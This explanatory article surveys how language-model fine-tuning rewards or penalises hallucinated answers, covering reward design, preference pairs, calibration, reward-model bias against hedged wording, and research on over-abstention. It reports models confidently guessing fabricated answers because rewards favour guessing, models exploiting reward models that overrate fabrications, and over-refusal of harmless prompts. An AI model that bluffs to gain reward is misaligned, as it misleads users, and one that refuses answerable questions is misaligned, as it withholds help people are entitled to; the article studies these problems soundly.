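# Penalising hallucinated answers in the fine-tuning of language models: reward design, calibrated confidence and over-abstention

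## What is a hallucination penalty, and where does it act in fine-tuning?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes present false or made-up statements, called hallucinations, as fact. A hallucination penalty is a part of the training signal that scores a fabricated answer below an admission of ignorance. Developers apply it during fine-tuning, after the model has learned in pretraining to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, they adjust the model toward the responses they want by giving it good examples to imitate, comparing its responses with one another, or scoring them.

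One question shows what the penalty has to do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. A model can respond to this question with the right date, a wrong date, or "I don't know". The last is an abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge.

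Any signal that scores or compares these responses ranks them, whether or not its designer thought about the order. A binary reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, ranks the right date first and ties the other two. Guessing therefore never scores lower than abstaining and sometimes scores higher, which is a large part of why models guess. A three-way reward of +1 for correct, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong breaks the tie. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI's own guidance fixes only the order, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The size of the gaps between the three depends on the use, because a made-up capacity limit for an elevator does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. The gaps also determine how likely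 an answer must be to be right before giving it has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

### How a ranking becomes a training signal

The classic recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. They first had contractors write good responses to prompts and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Then contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks up into pairs (nine responses give 36), and on these pairs the team trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Training minimises

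$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the rater preferred, $y_l$ the other one, $r$ the reward model's number, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two rewards therefore stands for the log odds that a rater prefers one response to the other.

A hallucination penalty can arise at this step without anyone specifying it. If raters pick "I don't know" over a wrong date nine times in ten, the reward model should learn a reward gap of about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) in favour of abstaining. If they can't tell that the date is wrong and prefer a specific answer to none, the gap is negative, and the reward model scores the fabricated date above abstaining. The comparisons are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

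In the last step the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (here one called PPO, proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring responses more probable. The quantity it tries to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the version it started from. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they assign to responses, and $\beta$ sets its weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

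The KL penalty also limits the effect of a hallucination penalty. In the optimal model for this objective, each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a model starts out answering the birthday question with "I don't know" 1% of the time and with a wrong date otherwise, and abstaining gets a reward 1 higher than a wrong date. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of abstaining grow about sevenfold, and the optimal model still fabricates a date 93% of the time. With the same reward and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds grow by a factor of 22,000, and the optimal model almost always abstains.

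RLHF lowered hallucination in InstructGPT, even though the reward had no separate term for fabrication. On tasks such as summarising, where a response should use only information from the input, 21% of InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the solution just described and solved it for the reward. The reward of a response then equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when two responses to the same prompt meet in a comparison. What remains is a loss on the model itself:

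$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

A developer adds a hallucination penalty to the training data as a preference pair, in which "I don't know" is preferred to an invented date. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. A single pair shows which answer is better but not by how much, so it can't express that a wrong drug dose is ten times worse than a wrong birthday.

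Many of the newer methods feed numerical rewards into group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of responses (64 in that paper) and scores them. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses that scored above the average more probable and those below it less probable. The loss still includes a KL penalty.

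The effect of a score therefore depends on the other scores in its group. Take four responses to the birthday question, three wrong dates and one "I don't know". If the reward gives −1 to everything except a correct answer, all four scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. If it gives 0 for abstaining, the average is −0.75. The abstention is 0.75 above it and each fabrication 0.25 below, so training moves the model toward abstaining. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-response version of this example to argue for a three-way reward. In a group with two correct answers, one abstention and one error, the average is +0.25, so the same score of 0 makes abstaining less probable.

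The scores need not come from human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced a family of openly documented models, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and 0 if not. It called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *ReSyn* (2026) still describes the method in those terms. No rater compares two responses, so strictly this isn't preference training, but it belongs to the subject because the algorithm and the KL penalty carry over and whoever writes the reward decides how the three outcomes rank. A penalty is also easy to write, because a program or a second language model can use a reference answer to classify each response as correct, abstaining or wrong, and the reward function can give each class its own score.

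### Which non-answers count as abstention

That sorting needs a rule for what counts as an abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle questions they should not answer outright, uses a language model as judge. The judge is instructed to count "I don't know", "I am not sure" and responses that point out a fault in the question as abstentions, but not direct answers without sufficient caveats. Some responses fall in between, disclaiming any answer and then supplying one ("I can't answer the question, but I suppose..."). Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) call this partial abstention in *Know Your Limits*. If a grader counts such a response as an abstention, a wrong guess goes unpenalised.

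The survey by Wen and colleagues uses "abstention" for every refusal to answer, including refusals on grounds of human values. Those are better called "refusals", because they are a separate matter from not knowing the answer. A model that declines to explain how to build a weapon may know exactly how, and knowing more would not make its answer any more acceptable. Safety training can also make models refuse too much. According to *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (2024), studies of over-refusal conclude that models which effectively refuse toxic prompts also refuse harmless ones that merely look toxic. A model's score on such a test is weak evidence of whether it withholds facts it knows.

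When a model should abstain for lack of knowledge, the right label may depend on the question alone or on the model too. Some questions can't be answered by anyone from the material given. The dataset SQuAD2, for instance, pairs some of its questions with passages that don't contain the answer. Every model should abstain on these, so the people who build the dataset can write the label once. Other questions have an answer that a particular model doesn't know. Wen and colleagues give the example of PUQA, a set of questions about scientific literature from 2023, which the tested models had never seen. A model with later training data might answer them easily, so the right label depends on both the question and the model, and it can change during training. If developers tune a penalty only on questions without answers, the model may learn to spot odd questions without getting better at spotting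 gaps in what it knows.

### One test, several numbers

In an invented example, a test has 100 questions, 90 with an established answer and 10 with none. Before training with a penalty, a model answers all 100 and gets 55 right. After training, it answers 60, gets 48 right and abstains on the other 40.

| Measure | Meaning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers, out of all questions | 55% | 48% |
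| Hallucination rate | wrong answers, out of all questions | 45% | 12% |
| Coverage | questions answered, out of all questions | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | correct answers, out of questions answered | 55% | 80% |
| Over-abstention | abstentions where the model would have been right | 0 | 7 |

Accuracy fell by 7 points while accuracy on attempted questions rose by 25, so a paper that reports only one of these figures can make this training look like a failure or a success. Wei and colleagues combine the outcomes into a truthfulness score, which by default is accuracy minus the hallucination rate. The model's score rose from 10 to 36. This score is also the average reward over the test if a correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a hallucination −1, so a model trained on that reward is tested on the same quantity it was trained to maximise.

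Over-abstention is harder to define. Of the 40 abstentions, 33 fall on questions the earlier model got wrong and 7 on questions it got right. Only those 7 are a loss, and they make up 13% of the 55 questions it had answered correctly. One formula in Wen and colleagues' survey instead counts every abstention on a question that people have labelled as answerable. If 32 of the 40 abstentions fall among the 90 answerable questions, that formula gives 36%, even though the earlier model got most of those 32 questions wrong. Accuracy depends on the definition too. A measure that also credits abstentions on unanswerable questions would give the trained model 48 plus 8, or 56%, slightly better than before.

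Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the model writes a probability of being right next to each of its 60 answers. It writes 90% next to 40 answers, of which 36 are right, and 60% next to the other 20, of which 12 are right. The model is perfectly calibrated on this test. Had it written 95% every time, it would have been 15 percentage points too confident, since only 80% of the answers are right. Expected calibration error is the average of such gaps over groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A model that wrote 80% next to all 60 answers would also have an error of zero, even though its stated confidence would not help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Proper scoring rules avoid that weakness because they give the highest average reward for an honest probability on each answer.

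### What the trainer cannot see

All of these signals depend on whether an answer is right, but a developer would like to reward the model for answering when it knows and abstaining when it doesn't. Ouyang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tried to evaluate honesty. They wrote that this would require comparing a model's output with its beliefs. Since they could not infer those beliefs, they measured whether the model's statements were true.

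Correctness is an imperfect measure of a model's knowledge. A random guess at a birthday is right once in 365 times, and a correct guess earns the same reward as an answer based on knowledge. A slip on a fact that the model usually gets right draws the same penalty as a fabrication. An abstention gives the trainer even less information about the model's knowledge, because there is no answer to check. The 7 needless abstentions in the invented test can be identified only because the earlier model had answered those questions. The problem also affects unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) presents evidence that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can represent internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain.

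Researchers therefore estimate what a model knows from its behaviour. For some of their experiments, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and marked the question as outside the model's knowledge if none was correct. This test is sensible for many questions but would be weak for birthdays, because 256 independent random guesses include the right date about half the time. The test would therefore count a model that knew no birthdays as knowing about half of them. Real models don't spread their guesses evenly over the calendar, so the actual share could be well above or below half.

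Agreement between samples is another clue to whether a model knows an answer. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term confabulation for answers given without enough knowledge, which tend to contradict one another when the question is repeated. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave fit that description. But a model can also give the same wrong date every time, and it would then pass this test without knowing the answer.

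## Why does ordinary fine-tuning teach models to guess?

Ordinary fine-tuning has no penalty for hallucination, and two common kinds of reward favour guessing. Binary rewards score "I don't know" no higher than a fabrication. When the reward is based on human preferences, raters and the reward models trained on their choices tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt.

### Under a binary reward, abstaining never pays

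Suppose a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right. Under a binary reward, giving that answer gets $p$ on average and abstaining gets 0. Guessing therefore has a higher average reward whenever $p$ is above zero, even if the model is picking someone's birthday at random.

Kalai and colleagues prove the general result that a model's best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Their proof assumes that a question has a finite list of plausible responses, and that the grader accepts at least one of them and gives every abstention 0. Whatever the model believes about which responses are correct, their probabilities must add up to at least 1, so at least one response has some chance of being right and an expected score above 0. The result holds for both weak and strong models. It also holds for models that can search the web, as Kalai and colleagues noted in 2025, because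 the best guess still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

The same arithmetic applies in training. If a share $q$ of the responses in a GRPO group is right, each correct response scores $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ after normalisation and every other response scores $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. Suppose a model that doesn't know a birthday samples 64 random dates. At least one date is right in about 16% of such groups. If exactly one is right, it scores about +7.9 and the others score −0.13 each. An "I don't know" in place of one of the wrong dates would also score −0.13. If no date is right, every response scores zero and the model learns nothing from the group. So the reward never makes abstaining more probable, and it makes abstaining less probable on every question where the model sometimes abstains and sometimes gets the answer right. Only the KL penalty counteracts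 this, and it only pulls the model back toward its starting rate of abstention.

Kalai and colleagues focus mostly on a slower route, through benchmarks. Developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by their scores on popular tests, so a test that rewards guessing can favour models that guess, even if developers never train on it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades chat responses from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as hallucinations, so an abstention can score below a fabrication.

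Accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The first, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, so it had lower accuracy despite making far fewer errors. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% to 20.2%. Its accuracy had apparently been lower because it abstained when its guesses were weaker, not because it had less knowledge.

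The same team tested a simple safeguard on four stronger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points, while accuracy minus the error rate rose by 7 to 23 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself.

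None of this evidence comes from a training experiment. The proof shows which response has the highest expected score, but training may not find it. The survey documents an incentive but doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on this test, so it evidently considers more than headline accuracy.

### Raters and reward models mark down doubt

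Preference training need not share this fault, since a rater is free to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong date. In practice, raters have tended to prefer confident answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of overconfident wording in base models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and human feedback. They identified RLHF as a key contributor and found that human annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty. When prompted to express their confidence, the 2023 models they tested, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, were wrong in 47% of the answers they worded confidently.

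In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave 25 people obscure questions about capital cities, along with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. People relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones ("The answer is...") about as often. After an expression of doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A hedge on an unreliable answer should have this effect, yet it counts against the response in a preference comparison.

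Newer reward models still have the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. They used multiple-choice questions from four datasets covering maths, reasoning and general knowledge, and presented each answer both plainly and after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model would rank the plain correct answer first, then the hedged correct one, then the hedged wrong one, and the plain wrong one last. The models instead scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, except for a model from the Allen Institute for AI on one dataset.

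The reward models also picked correct answers less often when those answers were hedged, by 22.6 percentage points on average and by 9.4 to 30.6 points depending on the model. Their preference for directness depended little on whether they could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the leading model scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged one in 99.7% of cases where it could identify that answer, and in 98.6% of cases where it could not.

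Fein and colleagues also found a cheap correction. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain answers with the same content, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. With $v$ as that direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation $h$ by

$$h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

before the model computed its reward, which removes whatever part of the activation lies along $v$. The accuracy lost to hedging shrank to less than 2 points in every model, and in two of them hedged answers now did slightly better. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. On MMLU the leading model now favoured the plain version of the correct answer in 65.4% of the cases where it could identify that answer and in 33.7% of those where it could not. This is much closer to what a developer would want, although the corrected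 model now favours a needless hedge in about a third of the cases it gets right.

A related correction for stated confidence was less dependable. In one case, the full-strength correction doubled the correlation between the confidence level a reward model favoured and its accuracy, but in two others it cut that correlation by more than half. A weaker version avoided these drops.

Fein and colleagues scored ready-made answers and did not train a language model on the rewards, so their results show a pressure that the rewards could put on a model but not how training would change its behaviour. They also tested hedged answers rather than abstentions. A reward model that gives a lower score to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Paris" might score a bare "I don't know" higher or lower than that.

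### Abstention before and after training

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tests whether training itself lowers abstention by comparing the same model's responses to unanswerable mathematics problems before and after training. The problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000, many from competitions. OpenAI's o3-mini made some of them unanswerable by deleting a necessary fact, making one vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question. For example, one original problem concerns subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015, and the altered version says only "some positive integers".

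Such changes are hard to check, because it can take mathematical work to tell whether a competition problem still has an answer. Two of the researchers reviewed 300 samples by hand and judged about 87% of o3-mini's changes correct, though they agreed with each other only moderately. For testing, the researchers used 246 altered problems that people had verified.

The team trained four small open models with PPO and a binary reward, and every prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. When the training data contained only answerable problems, all four models abstained less often on unanswerable ones. Shi and colleagues put the largest relative decline at more than 80%, though the starting rates were already low. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on a human-written set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

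They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares the models trained without and with this change.

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable problems | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AMC 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
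| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

Shi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal. That is fair for MATH-500 but less so for AMC 23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points. The smallest model gained almost nothing when unanswerable problems made up 10% of the data, and it began to abstain only at 30%. At 50%, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model.

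The reward stayed binary throughout, and only the questions changed. This fits the expected-value argument, because "I don't know" had become the correct answer to some of them. On a solvable problem that the model couldn't solve, a guess still earned at least as much as an abstention. This kind of training can therefore teach a model to recognise unsolvable problems without rewarding it for abstaining on solvable ones beyond its ability.

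Abstention also spread to questions outside mathematics. On SelfAware, a set of factual questions with no known answer (such as where all aliens live), abstention rose from 1% to 94% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 9% to 99% in its instruction-tuned version. This could mean that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, as Shi and colleagues conclude, or that they had come to say "I don't know" to nearly every factual question. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations because all the answerable questions were mathematical.

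A model that fails to abstain hasn't always made up an answer, either. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tested five reasoning models on problems from the same collection, and they abstained on between 17% and 54% of them. In some of the remaining cases, the model gave no answer because it repeated itself until it reached its limit of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When the researchers interrupted the reasoning in these cases and asked for an answer, the model correctly abstained at some point in more than half of them.

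*AbstentionBench* is much broader, with 20 datasets, 20 models and over 35,000 questions that call for abstention. These include questions with no known answer, false premises, outdated facts or missing context. Its best-known result is that training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. This figure comes from comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. Both learned to reason by imitating the written-out reasoning of stronger models, so the comparison provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. The judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

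The benchmark's results for each published stage of Tulu 3 provide more direct evidence. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and again during DPO, then fell after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Questions with missing context were an exception, as abstention on them fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The decline in the last stage is what we would expect from the binary-reward argument. The gain from DPO counts against any claim that preference training always favours bluffing, since this particular set of preference pairs made the model more likely to abstain, whatever biases raters have in general.

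The models in *AbstentionBench*, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now several generations old, and some later ones abstain very well when the prompt offers that option. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species names and allowed them to answer "NA". GPT-5 recognised 97.5% of the names as unknown, while the small Llama-3.2-3B recognised only 8%. But when the prompt didn't offer the option to abstain, in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered about 93% of the SimpleQA questions and got about 44% of all questions wrong. The two tests differ in more than the prompt, since invented names may be easier to spot than gaps in knowledge of real facts. Neither test compares a model before and after training, so they don't show whether reasoning training still lowers abstention.

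### Fabrications inside rewarded answers

Rewards based on the final answer can also reinforce false statements made earlier in the response. A reasoning model might suggest that Mount Everest is in Arizona, take it back, and finish with the right answer. Because that answer earns the reward, training raises the probability of the whole response, including the false claim. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tested whether models retain such claims.

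One study trained six open models with GRPO on questions about a collection of stories and articles, and separately on trivia. It extracted false statements from responses with a correct final answer and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the fabrication and three plausible alternatives as the options. It then measured how often the model picked its own fabrication just before the update that reinforced it and at later points in training. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. For fabrications that the models produced on questions outside the training set, it rose by 0.17 points.

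On the trivia questions, the models memorised claims they had retracted about as strongly as those they had let stand, with a difference of at most 0.18 points. Memorisation was stronger on harder questions, and Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that GRPO's normalisation may explain this. If only one response in a group of eight is correct, it gets a score of about 2.6, but if seven are correct, each gets only 0.4. A fabrication in a rare correct response is therefore reinforced much more strongly. A small KL penalty reduced the memorisation by only about half a point.

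The models also became less likely to reject the fabrications. When Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the alternatives with "None of the above", making that the correct answer, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the fabrication had been reinforced. There was no consistent change for fabrications from outside the training set.

Picking an option from a list is not the same as volunteering a falsehood, and the researchers don't equate the two. But they found that the probability of generating the fabrication in response to the original question rose sharply after the update, which makes an effect on free text more plausible. The comparison group is a weakness because it came from questions the models never trained on. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of training on a question, but it can't fully separate the effect of rewarding a fabrication from other effects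 of practising that question. If the reward is responsible, penalising wrong final answers would not be enough to prevent the problem, because the final answers in these responses were correct.

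## How can preference data teach a model to prefer "I don't know" to a fabrication?

A preference pair can mark "I don't know" as the better of two responses, which a binary reward can't do. But abstaining should be preferred only on questions the model can't answer, and those differ from one model to the next. Developers therefore build the pairs from the model's own answers. They ask the model each training question several times, check the answers, and use the results to decide whether to mark abstaining as the better or worse response.

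### From sampled answers to pairs

A developer can build preference pairs by sampling a model's answer to each question several times, say ten, and checking which answers are correct. Asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model names Jane Austen all ten times. It evidently knows the answer, so the developer writes a pair in which "Jane Austen" is preferred to "I don't know". Asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, it gives ten wrong dates, so "I don't know" is preferred to one of them, say 3 July. If the model never abstained in its samples, the developer takes the abstention from a template. For many questions, some samples are right and others wrong. The natural ranking is then correct answer, abstention, wrong answer, which can supply up to three pairs.

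The number of samples strongly affects which questions count as unknown. Suppose the developer treats a question as unknown only if every sample is wrong. A question that the model gets right with probability $p$ then counts as unknown with probability $(1-p)^N$, where $N$ is the number of samples. With one sample, this probability is one half when $p$ is 50%. With ten samples, it is one half when $p$ is about 7%, and with the 256 that Wei and colleagues drew, when $p$ is about 0.3%.

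Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found a similar effect in a method that uses numerical rewards instead of pairs but also treats a question as unknown when none of the sampled answers is correct. Their model abstained on 57% of test questions after training with four samples per question, and on 41% with eight. Using sixteen made little further difference.

### Relabelling, the supervised forerunner

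Researchers put abstentions into examples for the model to imitate before they put them into preference pairs. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the reference. Their main method always kept the true answer as the target, and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. A variant replaced the answer to every missed question with an expression of ignorance, such as "It is not known". Later papers usually use the name R-Tuning for something closer to the variant. For example, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes it as assigning targets such as "I don't know" to questions outside the model's knowledge.

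The variant gave far fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained this way answered 44% of the questions and got 86% of those right, which works out at 38% of all questions right and 6% wrong. After ordinary fine-tuning on the true answers, the same model got 64% right and 36% wrong. Zhang and colleagues preferred their main method partly because replacing answers discards useful training labels.

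Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, help explain why relabelling works. They argue that a model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, so it learns the kind of response that does best on unfamiliar questions in general and gives that kind of response to new ones. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on three versions of TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. When all the targets were true answers, the model made more errors as the test questions became less familiar. When the target for unfamiliar questions was "I don't know", it increasingly abstained instead. The third version had the same number of "I don't know" targets but did not match them to unfamiliar questions, and the model's rate of abstention no longer depended on familiarity. Abstention targets therefore have to be matched to unfamiliar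 questions, which is why developers use sampling to identify those questions.

Preference pairs can teach a model to rank a correct answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a fabrication. Imitation training with "I don't know" as the target makes that response more probable, but doesn't teach the model how it ranks against the other two.

### Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback

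Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, put the full order into a reward model. Their method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), chooses one kind of pair for each question:

| Sampled answers | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Correct answer | Abstention |
| Some correct | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| None correct | Abstention | Wrong answer |

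The pairs in the middle row, for questions that the model sometimes gets right, never compare an answer with an abstention. The choice between the two is hardest on these questions, and the reward model has to extrapolate from the clear cases.

For questions without a reference answer, Xu and colleagues ranked answering above abstaining if more than about half of the samples gave the same answer, and abstaining above answering if fewer did. This test is cheaper but noisier than checking against a reference answer.

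The team trained a reward model on ordinary helpfulness data and then on the new pairs, and used it to train Llama 2 Chat 7B with PPO. The extra pairs were needed because the helpfulness reward model ranked the responses correctly in only 27% of the pairs that lay beyond the model's knowledge, when tested on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on the new pairs raised this to 65%.

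On TriviaQA, RLKF cut wrong answers from 39% to 18% of all questions, while correct answers fell from 59% to 50%. On arithmetic, RLKF got 32% right and 12% wrong, while PPO with a three-way reward of +1, 0 and −1 got 28% right and 32% wrong.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning was less clear. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses gave 52% right and 38% wrong on arithmetic, so it kept many more correct answers than RLKF. On GSM8K, however, the fine-tuned model abstained on about 80% of the questions and got under 5% right, whereas RLKF got 17% right. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. But RLKF had trained on GSM8K questions, though without their answers, and the supervised model had not, so the gap could come from the method, the data or both.

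### When the reward model doesn't know either

A reward model is also a language model with gaps in its knowledge. It has to score an answer that gives 3 July as someone's birthday even if it can't tell whether the date is right. Kang and colleagues found that its scores for unfamiliar answers depend on the unfamiliar examples in its training data, as a question-answering model's responses do. They trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the reward models predicted high rewards for unfamiliar answers, including wrong ones. When they were all wrong, the predictions moved toward 0.

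Kang and colleagues found that reward models do more damage when they overestimate rewards than when they underestimate them. Reinforcement learning searches for responses with high rewards, so a model can learn to produce fabrications that the reward model overrates, while an underrated answer only becomes less common. They proposed conservative reward models, which they train to avoid overestimating the reward of unfamiliar responses. In tests on biographies and on plots of books and films, language models trained with these wrote factual text more reliably than those trained with standard reward models or supervised fine-tuning.

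The same caution would help with short answers. If the reward model scores every unfamiliar date low, "I don't know" can outscore a made-up birthday even when the reward model hasn't learned the real one. But the reward model would also mark down correct answers that the trained model has learned and it hasn't.

### Pairs that compare how sure an answer sounds

A preference pair doesn't need to contain an abstention to discourage fabrication. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) built their pairs from the effect an answer has on a listener. They sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions from one model, the speaker, and had a second model, the listener, decide whether to accept each response. Because the listener didn't reliably follow an instruction to ignore its own knowledge, they blanked out the answer in each response and left only the wording around it.

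Each response is then right or wrong, and the listener accepts or rejects it. Correct answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects tie for first place. Correct answers that it rejects come next, and wrong answers that it accepts come last. Suppose the speaker answers the birthday question with "It's 3 July, I remember the party" in one sample and "Possibly 15 June, but I'm guessing" in another. Both dates are wrong, but the listener probably accepts only the first, so the second becomes the preferred response.

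The team trained three models on about 14,000 such pairs with DPO. In a human evaluation, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from models trained this way, and did not reject correct answers significantly more often. The models also began to say "I don't know" more often when they were likely to be wrong, although the team had not built any pairs around that phrase.

A wrong answer that the listener rejects ties for the top rank with a correct answer that it accepts, so no pair teaches the model that the correct answer is better. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also set the cut-off for acceptance at the listener's median score, so about half of the training responses counted as accepted, however many were correct.

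Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, worked with stated confidence instead of tone. They attached high and low confidence scores to identical responses and found that reward models preferred the high score whether the response was good or bad, a bias similar to the one against hedged wording. Their first remedy, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on four versions of each existing pair. With $y_c$ as the response that raters chose, $y_r$ as the one they rejected, and $h$ and $l$ as high and low confidence scores, it minimises

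$$-\log \sigma\big(R(y_c,h) - R(y_c,l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(R(y_r,l) - R(y_r,h)\big)$$

The reward model $R$ thus learns to favour high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones.

The other remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the stated confidence from the response, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of past rewards. The final reward is

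$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores 1 above the average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward. If it scores 1 below, the same statement costs 0.8.

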